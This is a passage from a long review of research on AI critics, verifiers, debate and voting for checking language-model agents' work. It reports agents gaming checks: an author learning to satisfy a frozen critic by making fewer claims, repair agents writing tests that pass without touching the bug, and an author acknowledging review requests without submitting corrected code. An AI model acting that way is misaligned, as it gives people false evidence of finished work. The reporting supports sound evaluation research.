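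As the author improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the critic needed new training examples. DeepSeek ran the critic many times on each new proof and had the second critic check the reported faults. If the second critic confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof was labelled with that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof was labelled 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, a proof whose fault is missed by every review is still labelled 1, which trains the next critic to overlook similar faults.

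For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 reviews. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

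*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) combines a similar reward with a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if eight separate reviews all approve it. Its critic outperformed GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning setting on a held-out set of proofs. However, a critic that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound proofs in a single review would reject about a third of them over eight independent reviews (1 − 0.95⁸).

### Why both sides have to keep learning

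The Berkeley researchers tested their game on short biographies, using Wikipedia to settle disputed claims. With Qwen3-8B as the author and eight sentences per biography, the share of correct claims rose from 65 to 89 per cent. Checking every claim during training, instead of only those the critic disputed, raised the share to 87 per cent and took 5.7 times as many checks.

The improvement on code was much smaller. Training with the critic raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on a group of programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 per cent. A method that used a fixed set of tests for each problem reached 55.9. For code, the stronger argument for the critic is that training with it took far fewer test runs, 192,000 compared with about 7.9 million for the fixed tests.

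The researchers also froze the critic while the author kept learning. Over three rounds on code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42 to 34 per cent, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39 per cent. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the author learned to avoid them without fixing its bugs.

On biographies, the result with a frozen critic looks good only if the number of claims is ignored. These figures are averages per biography for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

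| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The author trained against a frozen critic made fewer wrong claims partly because it made fewer claims overall. An agent that learns to satisfy its reviewer by attempting less would not serve users who want the whole job done.

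*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that learn by acting in simulated environments. A frozen critic's advice becomes less useful as the agent improves, so the paper proposes training the two together. *ExecuCritic* (2026) applies the idea to code by training a critic on the author's latest programs. The author and critic are both small add-ons to one frozen model, which keeps the extra overhead modest.

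### Planting errors for the critic to find

Models can also plant mistakes, as CriticGPT's contractors did. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a planter and a critic. The planter rewrites a correct step in a mathematics solution to include a subtle mistake.

To confirm that the new step is harmful, the software has a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The software keeps the pair only if at least 75 per cent of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. The critic then judges altered steps mixed with correct ones. If it catches the mistake, it earns +1 and the planter −1. If it misses, the rewards are reversed. The critic also loses reward when it rejects a correct step, so it can't win by rejecting every step.

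Chen and colleagues first taught the critic to imitate good critiques, which raised its average accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels, from 62.8 to 70.8 per cent. Two rounds of this game then raised it to 77.7 per cent, so imitation accounted for slightly more of the improvement than the game did.

On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the critic's average accuracy rose from 54.9 to 60.5 per cent, but the share of errors it caught fell from 64 to 53 per cent. The average rose because the critic rejected fewer correct steps. On long reasoning, this training therefore made the critic worse for users who mainly worry about accepting faulty work.

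The game also stopped improving the critic when one side became too strong. After one round, the planter fooled the newest critic only 13 per cent of the time, and a second round of training on those games cut the critic's accuracy from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. Pitting the planter against an older critic, which it fooled about a third of the time, produced the final score of 77.7.

Researchers have since extended error planting to whole software projects. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model alternates between inserting bugs and repairing them. Given simple instructions, the model inserted superficial one-line bugs and learned little from them. The researchers created harder bugs by turning its failed repairs into new tasks. Training on fresh bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) gives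 the two roles to separate models and adds a frozen teacher, which attempts each repair under the same limits as the student. In both systems, training makes the author better at repairs, but nobody has shown that it also produces a better reviewer of other agents' patches.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a reviewer more directly, by teaching a model to judge records of coding agents' work. In preliminary experiments, the model became much better at telling good attempts from bad ones. The experiments do not show whether agents that receive its reviews finish more tasks.

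### Using the author without its critic

If training has changed how the author works, the improvement should remain when there is no critic. It does in RLAC, whose final scores come from the author's first attempt without a critic, and for the helpful author in Kirchner and colleagues' game. These are the clearest cases in which criticism during training reduced the need for criticism afterwards.

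DeepSeek's author doesn't need a separate critic either, because it has learned to review its own proofs. In single attempts at 91 competition-style problems, it outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics. However, DeepSeek's own critic graded those attempts, and the author had been trained to satisfy an earlier version of it. Human experts graded the olympiad and Putnam results, but those results depended on dozens of reviews per proof, so they don't show how good the author is without review.

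SPC improves results only while the critic is in use, because the game never trains the model that solves the problems. When the critic checked each step and Qwen2.5-32B redid any step marked as wrong, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 78 to 83 per cent. A vote among five unreviewed solutions did almost as well, at 82 per cent, and combining the vote with the critic raised accuracy to 85 per cent.

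McAleese and colleagues didn't train an author with CriticGPT's help because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs in training data would lead to better authors, but noted that a critic with consistent biases could instead pass those biases on to the authors. Arnesen and colleagues measured how well a judge did after reading a debate, so their results don't show whether a trained debater gives better answers by itself.

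### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these games depend on a validator that only some tasks have. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers and used a single set of school mathematics problems. SPC also needs known answers, to check whether an altered step makes a solution fail. The Berkeley researchers expect their game to work for stories and scientific writing, but there is no reference answer for whether a story's ending is convincing. Their experiment with random verdicts shows how much the method relies on a sound validator.

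CriticGPT provides some evidence that a critic's skill can carry over to other tasks. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because the 24 per cent covers only flagged answers, and seeing a critique may also have made the contractors harsher.

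DeepSeek went further by training on proofs that no program could check, but mathematicians supplied the first labels, and they agree far more about what makes a proof valid than reviewers do about what makes a report good. Another approach replaces the validator with examples of expert work. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) traces it to image generation, where one model learns to produce pictures that another can't tell from real ones. RARO, a 2025 method that it cites, trains a critic and an author for reasoning tasks on the same principle and performs well without a checker for each task. The risk is that the author learns the easily imitated features of expert work, such as tone and layout, and still gets the substance wrong.

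## The case for more attempts, votes and tests instead of critics

Every critic uses computation that could have gone to more attempts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a critic that checks mathematical reasoning step by step and writes about 45,000 tokens per problem. The model that solves the problems writes about 5,300 tokens per attempt, so it could make eight attempts with the same number of tokens.

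Sceptics think extra attempts are usually a better use of resources than a critic if the user has a good way to choose among them. The user can run a test on each attempt or take the answer that most attempts agree on, and neither method depends on a model's opinion of the work.

### A perfect test and an imperfect critic

Suppose that each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. A perfect test accepts every right attempt and rejects every wrong one, so the user ends up without a right answer only if all n attempts are wrong. The chance of success is

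1 − 0.6^n.

Five attempts give a 92 per cent chance of a right answer, and more attempts bring the chance close to 100 per cent. If the test is replaced with a critic that accepts 90 per cent of right work and 30 per cent of wrong work, and the author retries until the critic accepts something, the acceptance formula shows that 67 per cent of accepted answers are right, however many attempts the author makes.

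| Attempts allowed | Right answer, with the test | Right answer accepted by the critic | Wrong answer accepted by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% | 33% |

After five attempts the critic has almost certainly accepted something, so a sixth would make little difference. Only a better critic can raise the ceiling on accuracy. If two critics with these error rates made independent mistakes and both had to approve, 86 per cent of accepted answers would be right. Earlier work cited in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found that more attempts can even lower accuracy when a system keeps the one the critic scores highest.

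The figures for the test hold only if the author has some chance of solving every task. If it always solves 40 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 60, it still averages 40 per cent, but repeated attempts add nothing. Real tasks fall between these two cases. GPT-5.2, for example, failed all 16 attempts at more than half of the HMMT problems in Guan and Du's tournaments.

A majority vote doesn't need a test, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 40 per cent of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins almost every large vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tests small models on hard science questions. Voting among 64 answers raised a Llama model's accuracy from 25 to 30 per cent, but left a Qwen model very slightly less accurate than it was with a single answer.

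### Early failures of self-correction

The sceptics' case began with experiments on the models of 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 76 to 42 per cent. Several wrong options in the common-sense questions often look relevant, so a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

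Earlier papers had reported large improvements on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these to the use of the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose to 90 per cent on the common-sense questions. But when a question has only a few options, guessing also raises the score under that rule, as long as no answer is repeated.

Huang and colleagues also found that the feedback in one Self-Refine experiment had partly made up for an incomplete request. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44 to 67 per cent on a constrained writing task. When they put the full requirements in the first instruction, the first drafts scored 82 per cent, and self-correction lowered that to 75.

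*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a simple program can check. The model had to combine four numbers to make 24, colour the points of a graph so that no linked pair shared a colour, or plan moves to rearrange a stack of blocks. A "mystery" version of the block puzzle disguised the names of the objects and moves. The table gives the percentage of 100 puzzles solved in each group.

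| Method | Make 24 | Graph colouring | Blocks | Mystery blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself, up to 15 rounds | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Program names the first error, up to 15 rounds | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 attempts, program picks a right one | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 attempts, program picks a right one | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

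GPT-4 accepted only 4 per cent of correct graph colourings and 6.5 per cent of incorrect ones when acting as a critic. Its approval was therefore slight evidence against a colouring, and verifier gain was negative. On the ordinary block puzzle, it accepted 85 per cent of correct plans and 19 per cent of incorrect ones, and self-criticism helped.

The sceptics' case rests mainly on the last three rows. When a reliable program decided which answers to accept, GPT-4 did about as well on most puzzles by starting afresh as by reading an account of its error. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. The exception was the block puzzle, where GPT-4 solved 87 per cent when told its first error, but only 72 per cent even with 25 fresh attempts. Voting barely helped on any puzzle, probably because right answers were rare and many different solutions were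 valid.

The same research group concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that models that can't criticise their own plans also can't improve by generating their own training data. DeepSeek's proof critics are a partial counterexample, because they labelled new training proofs without human help, though only after learning from mathematicians' scores.

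### What reasoning models have changed

Those results describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered without the long checking process of newer reasoning models. The newer models correct themselves as part of the attempt, so the 2023 experiments don't show that current models can't self-correct. But a further check by the same model still added almost nothing for the best reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested.

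Training has also produced critics that can compete with voting. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained critic with 8 billion parameters scores two answers, and the model that wrote them writes another only if the critic judges both wrong. With few attempts this was more accurate than voting, and with more attempts it was about as accurate and used fewer tokens. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the larger Qwen3-32B reached 77 per cent with the critic's help, using three quarters of the tokens that voting used. Part of the saving comes from stopping early on easy problems, whereas an ordinary vote always uses its full number of attempts.

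### Does debate add anything to a vote?

Huang and colleagues also compared a vote without debate to the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues, in which copies of a model read one another's answers before a final vote. On school mathematics, when both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83 per cent and the vote without debate scored 88.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, which it then puts back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it sees from the group.

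Suppose every urn has 10 balls, 4 of them for the right answer, and there are five agents. On average, two of the five answers will be right, so the agent adds two right balls and three wrong ones. It now has 6 right balls out of 15, which is still 40 per cent. In general, if an urn has A balls, a share p of them right, and the agent sees n answers, the expected share after a round is

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

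A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may drift towards or away from the truth, but the drifts cancel out over many debates. Voting, by contrast, amplifies a small advantage. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any other single answer, even with only a 40 per cent chance of choosing it, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly select it.

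The proof assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. It also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments, so a sound argument for the right answer persuades no better than a poor argument for a wrong one. Advocates of debate reject the second assumption because they expect the truth to be easier to defend. The proof therefore can't settle the dispute, but it shows what debate must achieve to help.

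Choi and colleagues then ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theory predicts. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer scored 72.1 per cent on average, the best form of debate scored 73.8 and a vote without debate scored 76.9. Most of the vote's lead comes from one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the same form of debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, both average about 73 per cent, although two rounds of debate require ten more answers than the vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote still leads by about 2 points when the arithmetic test is excluded.

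When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, debate averaged 82 to 84 per cent, well above the vote. So agents reach right answers during debates and then lose them. Having agents keep or adopt the majority's answer, which requires no key, improved on ordinary debate but did not beat the vote on average. When agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions, by 84 per cent to 82. On school mathematics with assigned roles, the vote scored higher, by 94 per cent to 89.

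### Debate between different models

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, for 36 comparisons per method. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20 per cent of its comparisons. Some methods corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, while the more cautious methods did little of either.

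One of the debate methods' successes supports the sceptics' case for tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, AgentVerse scored 86 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78 per cent for a single step-by-step answer. Unlike the other debate methods, AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the agents the results.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed models by choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent wrote. They report that mixing improved each method's score by 2.7 to 8.2 per cent over the average of its scores with each model alone. That comparison favours mixing, because a user could choose the better model. Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, mixing raised the average score of Du's method from 74.3 to 76.7 per cent but lowered AgentVerse's from 75.7 to 74.0.

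A single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0 per cent on the same nine benchmarks, slightly above the best of these mixtures. Zhang and colleagues also report that a mixture improves further when its agents are asked to reason step by step, so mixing may still have an advantage when the prompts are equally good. Still, the experiment supports using a critic from a different model family less strongly than its headline result suggests.

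Scale, a company that sells training data and uses debate to check it, reports a much larger benefit from debate. In its 2025 comparison, two models solved a problem separately, then debated if they disagreed with each other or with the answer under review, and a third model gave the verdict. On Scale's most advanced dataset, this method caught 82 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 23 per cent for a single model with its maximum reasoning budget. Debate also flagged correct answers as wrong more often, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests.

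That can be a good trade for a company that would rather discard sound data than sell faulty data. But the comparison doesn't show that the debate itself caught the errors. The debaters first made their own attempts, and a disagreement between those attempts and the submitted answer already suggests an error. Scale's baseline was one call to one model, so a vote among several separate attempts might have caught many of the same errors.

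### Comparisons at equal cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with voting, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and questions from two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques and debates, and worked out how accurate a vote would be with the same number of tokens. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably more accurate than voting, and in ten the method was reliably less accurate. Only two of those ten differences remain significant after a stricter correction for making so many comparisons, but voting was more accurate in all 18 comparisons where a model had to judge or rewrite its own work.

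The cleanest test compared letting the model pick the answer it judged best with having a program pick the most common one, using the same eight answers. On competition mathematics, the model's picks scored 52 per cent at 3 billion parameters, while the most common answer scored 69 per cent. At 7 billion, the gap was only about a point and could be due to chance. It narrowed mostly because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. When the model picked a different answer and one of the two was correct, the model's pick was the correct one in only a fifth to a third of cases.

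Researchers should also check whether a critic has any effect. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model tested judged every answer right, so it never retried. The method looked efficient because it made only one attempt per task.

More careful criticism can do better than a majority vote. In *RTLC* (2026), a model judges other models' answers ten times, then reviews the strengths and weaknesses of all ten judgments before giving a final verdict. That verdict differed from the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them.

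Critics built for proofs and solutions also do slightly better than voting. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* compares its critic with a rule that accepts an answer only if eight attempts all agree, which uses about as many output tokens. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers that the critic accepted were right (88 per cent), compared with 29 of the 35 that passed the unanimous vote (83 per cent). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. The critic also reads far more text than it writes, and if input tokens count too, the same number of tokens allows 19 attempts instead of eight.

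*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways to spend tokens on criticism. One combines up to 64 overall judgments of a solution. The other breaks the solution into parts, proposes specific errors and votes on whether each is real. With the same limit on how many correct solutions could be rejected, the second method caught at least as many faulty ones at every budget tested. However, it had more settings to tune, and each result comes from the settings that did best on the test data.

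*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer one agent on questions that require combining several facts. A message that one agent passes to another can't contain more information about the answer than the context it was based on. An ideal reasoner with the whole context would therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages. Real models overlook things in long contexts, so a shorter message may still help them. The argument doesn't apply to a critic that runs a program or looks up a source, because that adds information the original agent didn't have.

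The best method therefore depends mainly on how a user can recognise a right answer. If a reliable program can check the result, as with the puzzles, more attempts are hard to beat. A vote suits short answers to mathematics problems, unless the model tends to repeat the same mistake. In that case a trained critic or a careful comparison of attempts can work better, as the knockout tournaments on graduate science questions showed. None of these equal-budget comparisons tested coding agents on long tasks, where one attempt may use far more of the budget than a review of the finished patch.

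### Work that no one can count or test

A system can take a vote only if it can tell which answers match. Two sound reports on the same subject will differ in almost every sentence, so there is no most common report to choose. Mirzaei points out that self-criticism may do better on such work, partly because voting, its strongest competitor, is unavailable. Two correct programs may also look nothing alike, but a system can run them and group those with the same outputs, as GenCluster did at the informatics olympiad.

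Many of these tasks have no test either. A program can check that a report's links work and its totals add up, but it can't tell whether the report has answered the question or considered the most important objection. Without a critic, the practical option for a long report is often to accept the first draft or pick one of several at random, and a critic doesn't have to be very good to improve on that.

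### Tests written by agents

In software, agents often write the tests themselves, and a passing test may have nothing to do with the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings. An agent edits the routine and writes a test that checks that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

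To find out how common this is, they recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing 110 real bugs. They then reran each check on the original faulty program, the agent's version and the human developer's repair. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46 per cent also passed on the faulty program, so those checks gave no evidence that the bug was gone. When the agent worked without extra feedback, 24 per cent of its attempts ended with only this kind of passing check.

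A test can also be too narrow. Of the tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the agent's version, 27 per cent failed on the developer's repair. These tests depended on details of the agent's solution, so anyone who used them to choose between attempts would reject a correct patch.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore requires a set of tests to reproduce the bug, accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked that the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on one known repair. *OmniCode* (2026) adds several bad patches that the tests must reject, and finds that leaving them out greatly overstates how well agents write tests.

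Such tests make errors, as any critic does. If an author is right 40 per cent of the time, and its tests accept all correct patches and 10 per cent of wrong ones, 87 per cent of accepted patches will be correct, and extra attempts won't raise that figure. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that a test with a mistaken expectation can also send the agent in the wrong direction during the repair. Still, *REAgent* (2026) reports that such tests substantially improved its repairs, although many of them were faulty.

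Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent whether each passing check would have passed on the original program. With this information, 14 per cent of attempts ended with only irrelevant checks, compared with 21 per cent when the agent received a general reminder to consider its evidence. The agent repaired about the same share of bugs in both cases, 67 and 66 per cent respectively. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder helped, but the extra information had no detectable further benefit.

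Better evidence can still help whoever has to accept or reject the patch. A statistical model was better at predicting which repairs would pass the official tests when it included the kinds of checks that had passed, not just information about the task. Running the checks on the original program took a median of 11 seconds per attempt, so a user can quickly find out whether a passing test has anything to do with the bug.

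## Whether agents make good use of criticism

A critic can find a real fault without improving the work, because the author may ignore the report or fix the fault badly. A critic can also make the work worse by reporting a fault that isn't there, if the author changes the work in response. False acceptance and false alarm rates measure only the critic's accuracy, so they don't show whether review improves the author's final work.

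### Rescued and spoiled work

Let p again be the probability that the author gets a task right unaided. Suppose that criticism rescues a share r of the attempts that would have failed, and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd.

This is positive only if p is below r/(r + d).

Suppose that revising after criticism fixes 20 per cent of an author's incorrect work (r = 0.2) and spoils 10 per cent of its correct work (d = 0.1). Revision then raises accuracy only if the author was right less than about 67 per cent of the time beforehand. An author who was right 40 per cent of the time gains 12 percentage points from fixes and loses 4 from spoiled work, for a net gain of 8. An author who was right 80 per cent of the time gains 4 and loses 8, for a net loss of 4.

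Each share is the product of three probabilities. A review rescues an attempt when the critic reports the fault, the author acts on the report, and the repair works. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, r is 0.2. A review spoils an attempt when the critic raises a false alarm, the author acts on it, and the change breaks something. If those probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, d is 0.1.

If the author acts on every criticism instead of half of them, both r and d double, and the break-even point stays at 67 per cent. The weaker author's gain rises to 16 points and the stronger author's loss to 8. Acting on more criticism therefore only magnifies the effect that criticism already has. The break-even point moves only if the critic becomes more accurate, the author gets better at telling right criticism from wrong, or revisions become safer.

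### Accurate warnings that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that watches an agent work and predicts whether the attempt will fail. The critic, a small Qwen model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier attempts, rated a failing attempt as riskier than a successful one 94 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.94).

When the predicted risk of failure passed 60 per cent, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, making four versions. They tested these on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts, 30 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, and 202 simulated household tasks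 from ALFWorld. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of the four versions.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even its best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points. Qwen-3-8B gained 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed. This gain is statistically significant (p = 0.014) but smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

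In the spoiled attempts, the agent had the answer within its first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B at first correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, and failed. In other cases, each intervention set off a new search, which set off another intervention, until the agent ran out of steps. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks on which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3 to 46 per cent.

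A better critic would not have solved this. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57 per cent when left alone, 51 per cent when the critic interrupted it, and 49 per cent when it was interrupted at random just as often. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only the attempts that were going to fail, would have added 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Making two attempts and always keeping the better one would have added 7 to 11. Neither gain is achievable in practice, but the comparison supports the sceptics' preference for more attempts.

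However, the agent received only a warning that its action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. Models in Patel and colleagues' study received much more information, and repaired 91 per cent of the defects described to them. The warning experiment is strong evidence against interrupting an agent with vague alarms, but much weaker evidence against specific criticism of finished work.

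Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers run a pilot before switching such a critic on, using about 50 tasks with and without it to estimate p, r and d. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, which puts the break-even success rate at 18 per cent. The agent succeeded only 11 per cent of the time, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. The estimate of d is rough, though, because this agent gets only about five of the 50 tasks right.

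The pilot is mainly useful for preventing a disaster like MiniMax's, which would be obvious after 50 tasks. Extending its estimates to easier or harder tasks is riskier, because r and d may change too. The researchers' pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA list 58 rescued and 13 spoiled attempts for GLM-4.7. Those counts would imply a clear gain, but the success rates, which are safer evidence, show none.

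A critic that has learned which tasks are hard will predict failures well, but its alarms can be useless because the agent can't make a task easier by trying again. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well a monitor can distinguish successful from failed attempts by the same model at the same task. The critic's score of 0.94 doesn't measure this, because it pools attempts at different tasks, and the test set contained only 21 tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts, so acting on a critic's alarms would have to work better than simply starting again.

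### Accurate reviews that the author ignored

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that respond too little to criticism of their work. It compares two ways of organising criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in every role.

In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it for submission or sends it back. In the open discussion, three equal agents talk in turn. Any of them can reject or revise a candidate answer, and they can submit it only if all three approve. After a wrong submission, either group can try again.

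The discussion solved 89.2 per cent of the problems and the pipeline 85.2 per cent, although the pipeline had the more accurate reviewer. When that reviewer warned of an error, there was one 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the discussion. But a correct and useful criticism changed the next answer only 34 per cent of the time in the pipeline, compared with 94 per cent in the discussion. The next table shows what happened when the first candidate answer was wrong.

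| Outcome | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Revised, but still wrong | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Useful criticism neglected | 48.8% | 26.2% |

In the pipeline, the executor receives the review as separate advice, which it can acknowledge without changing its answer. In one attempt, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one anyway. In the discussion, a criticism can directly replace the shared candidate, and one objector can block a submission. These differences in the rules explain part of the gap, so the 94 per cent doesn't mean that agents in the discussion were three times as easy to persuade.

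The pipeline's executor was also better at resisting false alarms. When a reviewer wrongly criticised a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92 per cent of the time, while the discussion kept it 71 per cent of the time. In the calculation above, the discussion had both a higher r and a higher d. The higher r outweighed the higher d on these problems because a single attempt was right only 57 per cent of the time, which left many wrong answers to correct. The pipeline's resistance to false alarms might be more useful for an author who is nearly always right.

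To make the executor attend more closely to criticism, Yang and colleagues then required it to acknowledge each one. The share of useful criticisms that changed the answer instead fell from 34 to 18 per cent, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5 per cent. The executor could meet the requirement simply by writing an acknowledgement. Any procedure that makes the author reply to every finding, as UT Austin's does, therefore also needs to check what the author changed.

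Placing the criticism in the executor's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that agents use criticism more when it appears in the text they are working from. But useful criticism changed the answer only 23 per cent of the time in this version, less often than in the original pipeline, which solved fewer problems. Something other than responsiveness to criticism must therefore have contributed to the gain.

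A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same contrast between accurate reviews and responsive authors, but the ranking of the methods changed. The discussion used about 616,000 tokens per problem, enough for 33 single attempts. The study doesn't include a vote among that many attempts, so it doesn't show whether either form of criticism was a better use of tokens.

### Correct code changed to satisfy reviewers

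An author agent that accepts criticism too readily can introduce a reviewer's mistakes into its own work. *CMIP-Forge*, a climate research system described by Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026), shows both good and bad uses of criticism. Its author agent searches 6,581 papers, downloads climate simulation output, and writes and runs code to analyse it. Two reviewers, in these cases a Claude model and a GPT model, then examine the code and the figures and summary statistics from the run.

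In one analysis, an agent ranked climate simulations by how closely changes in El Niño's strength over time matched the historical record. A reviewer's criticism led the agent to recognise that this was unfair, because a simulation can reproduce how strong El Niño tends to be without reproducing when strong and weak periods occurred. Nothing ties a simulation's internal variations to real dates. The agent switched to a measure that ignores timing, and the ranking changed.

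Pantiukhin and colleagues describe reviewers that invented plausible-sounding physical constraints. When both reviewers made the same false objection, the author agent deferred to them and introduced errors into correct code, a failure the researchers call "socially-induced regression". They had tried to prevent this by telling the author agent to reject any criticism that contradicted the statistics from its run, and by choosing reviewers from different model families, but it still happened. They don't say how often, so the case shows only that the failure is possible.

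The same author could also be unresponsive. In four of the seven published analyses, it acknowledged a reviewer's request for a code change but finished without submitting corrected code for another review. An agent can therefore be both stubborn and compliant, so a harness needs to control both what counts as a reason to change the work and what the author must do after accepting one.

### Recording the evidence before reading the complaint

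An agent can better resist bad criticism of its work if it writes down what it has checked before reading the criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this with five of Google's Gemini models. The criticism came from simulated users, not critic agents, and mistaken complaints were usually brief and named no failing case.

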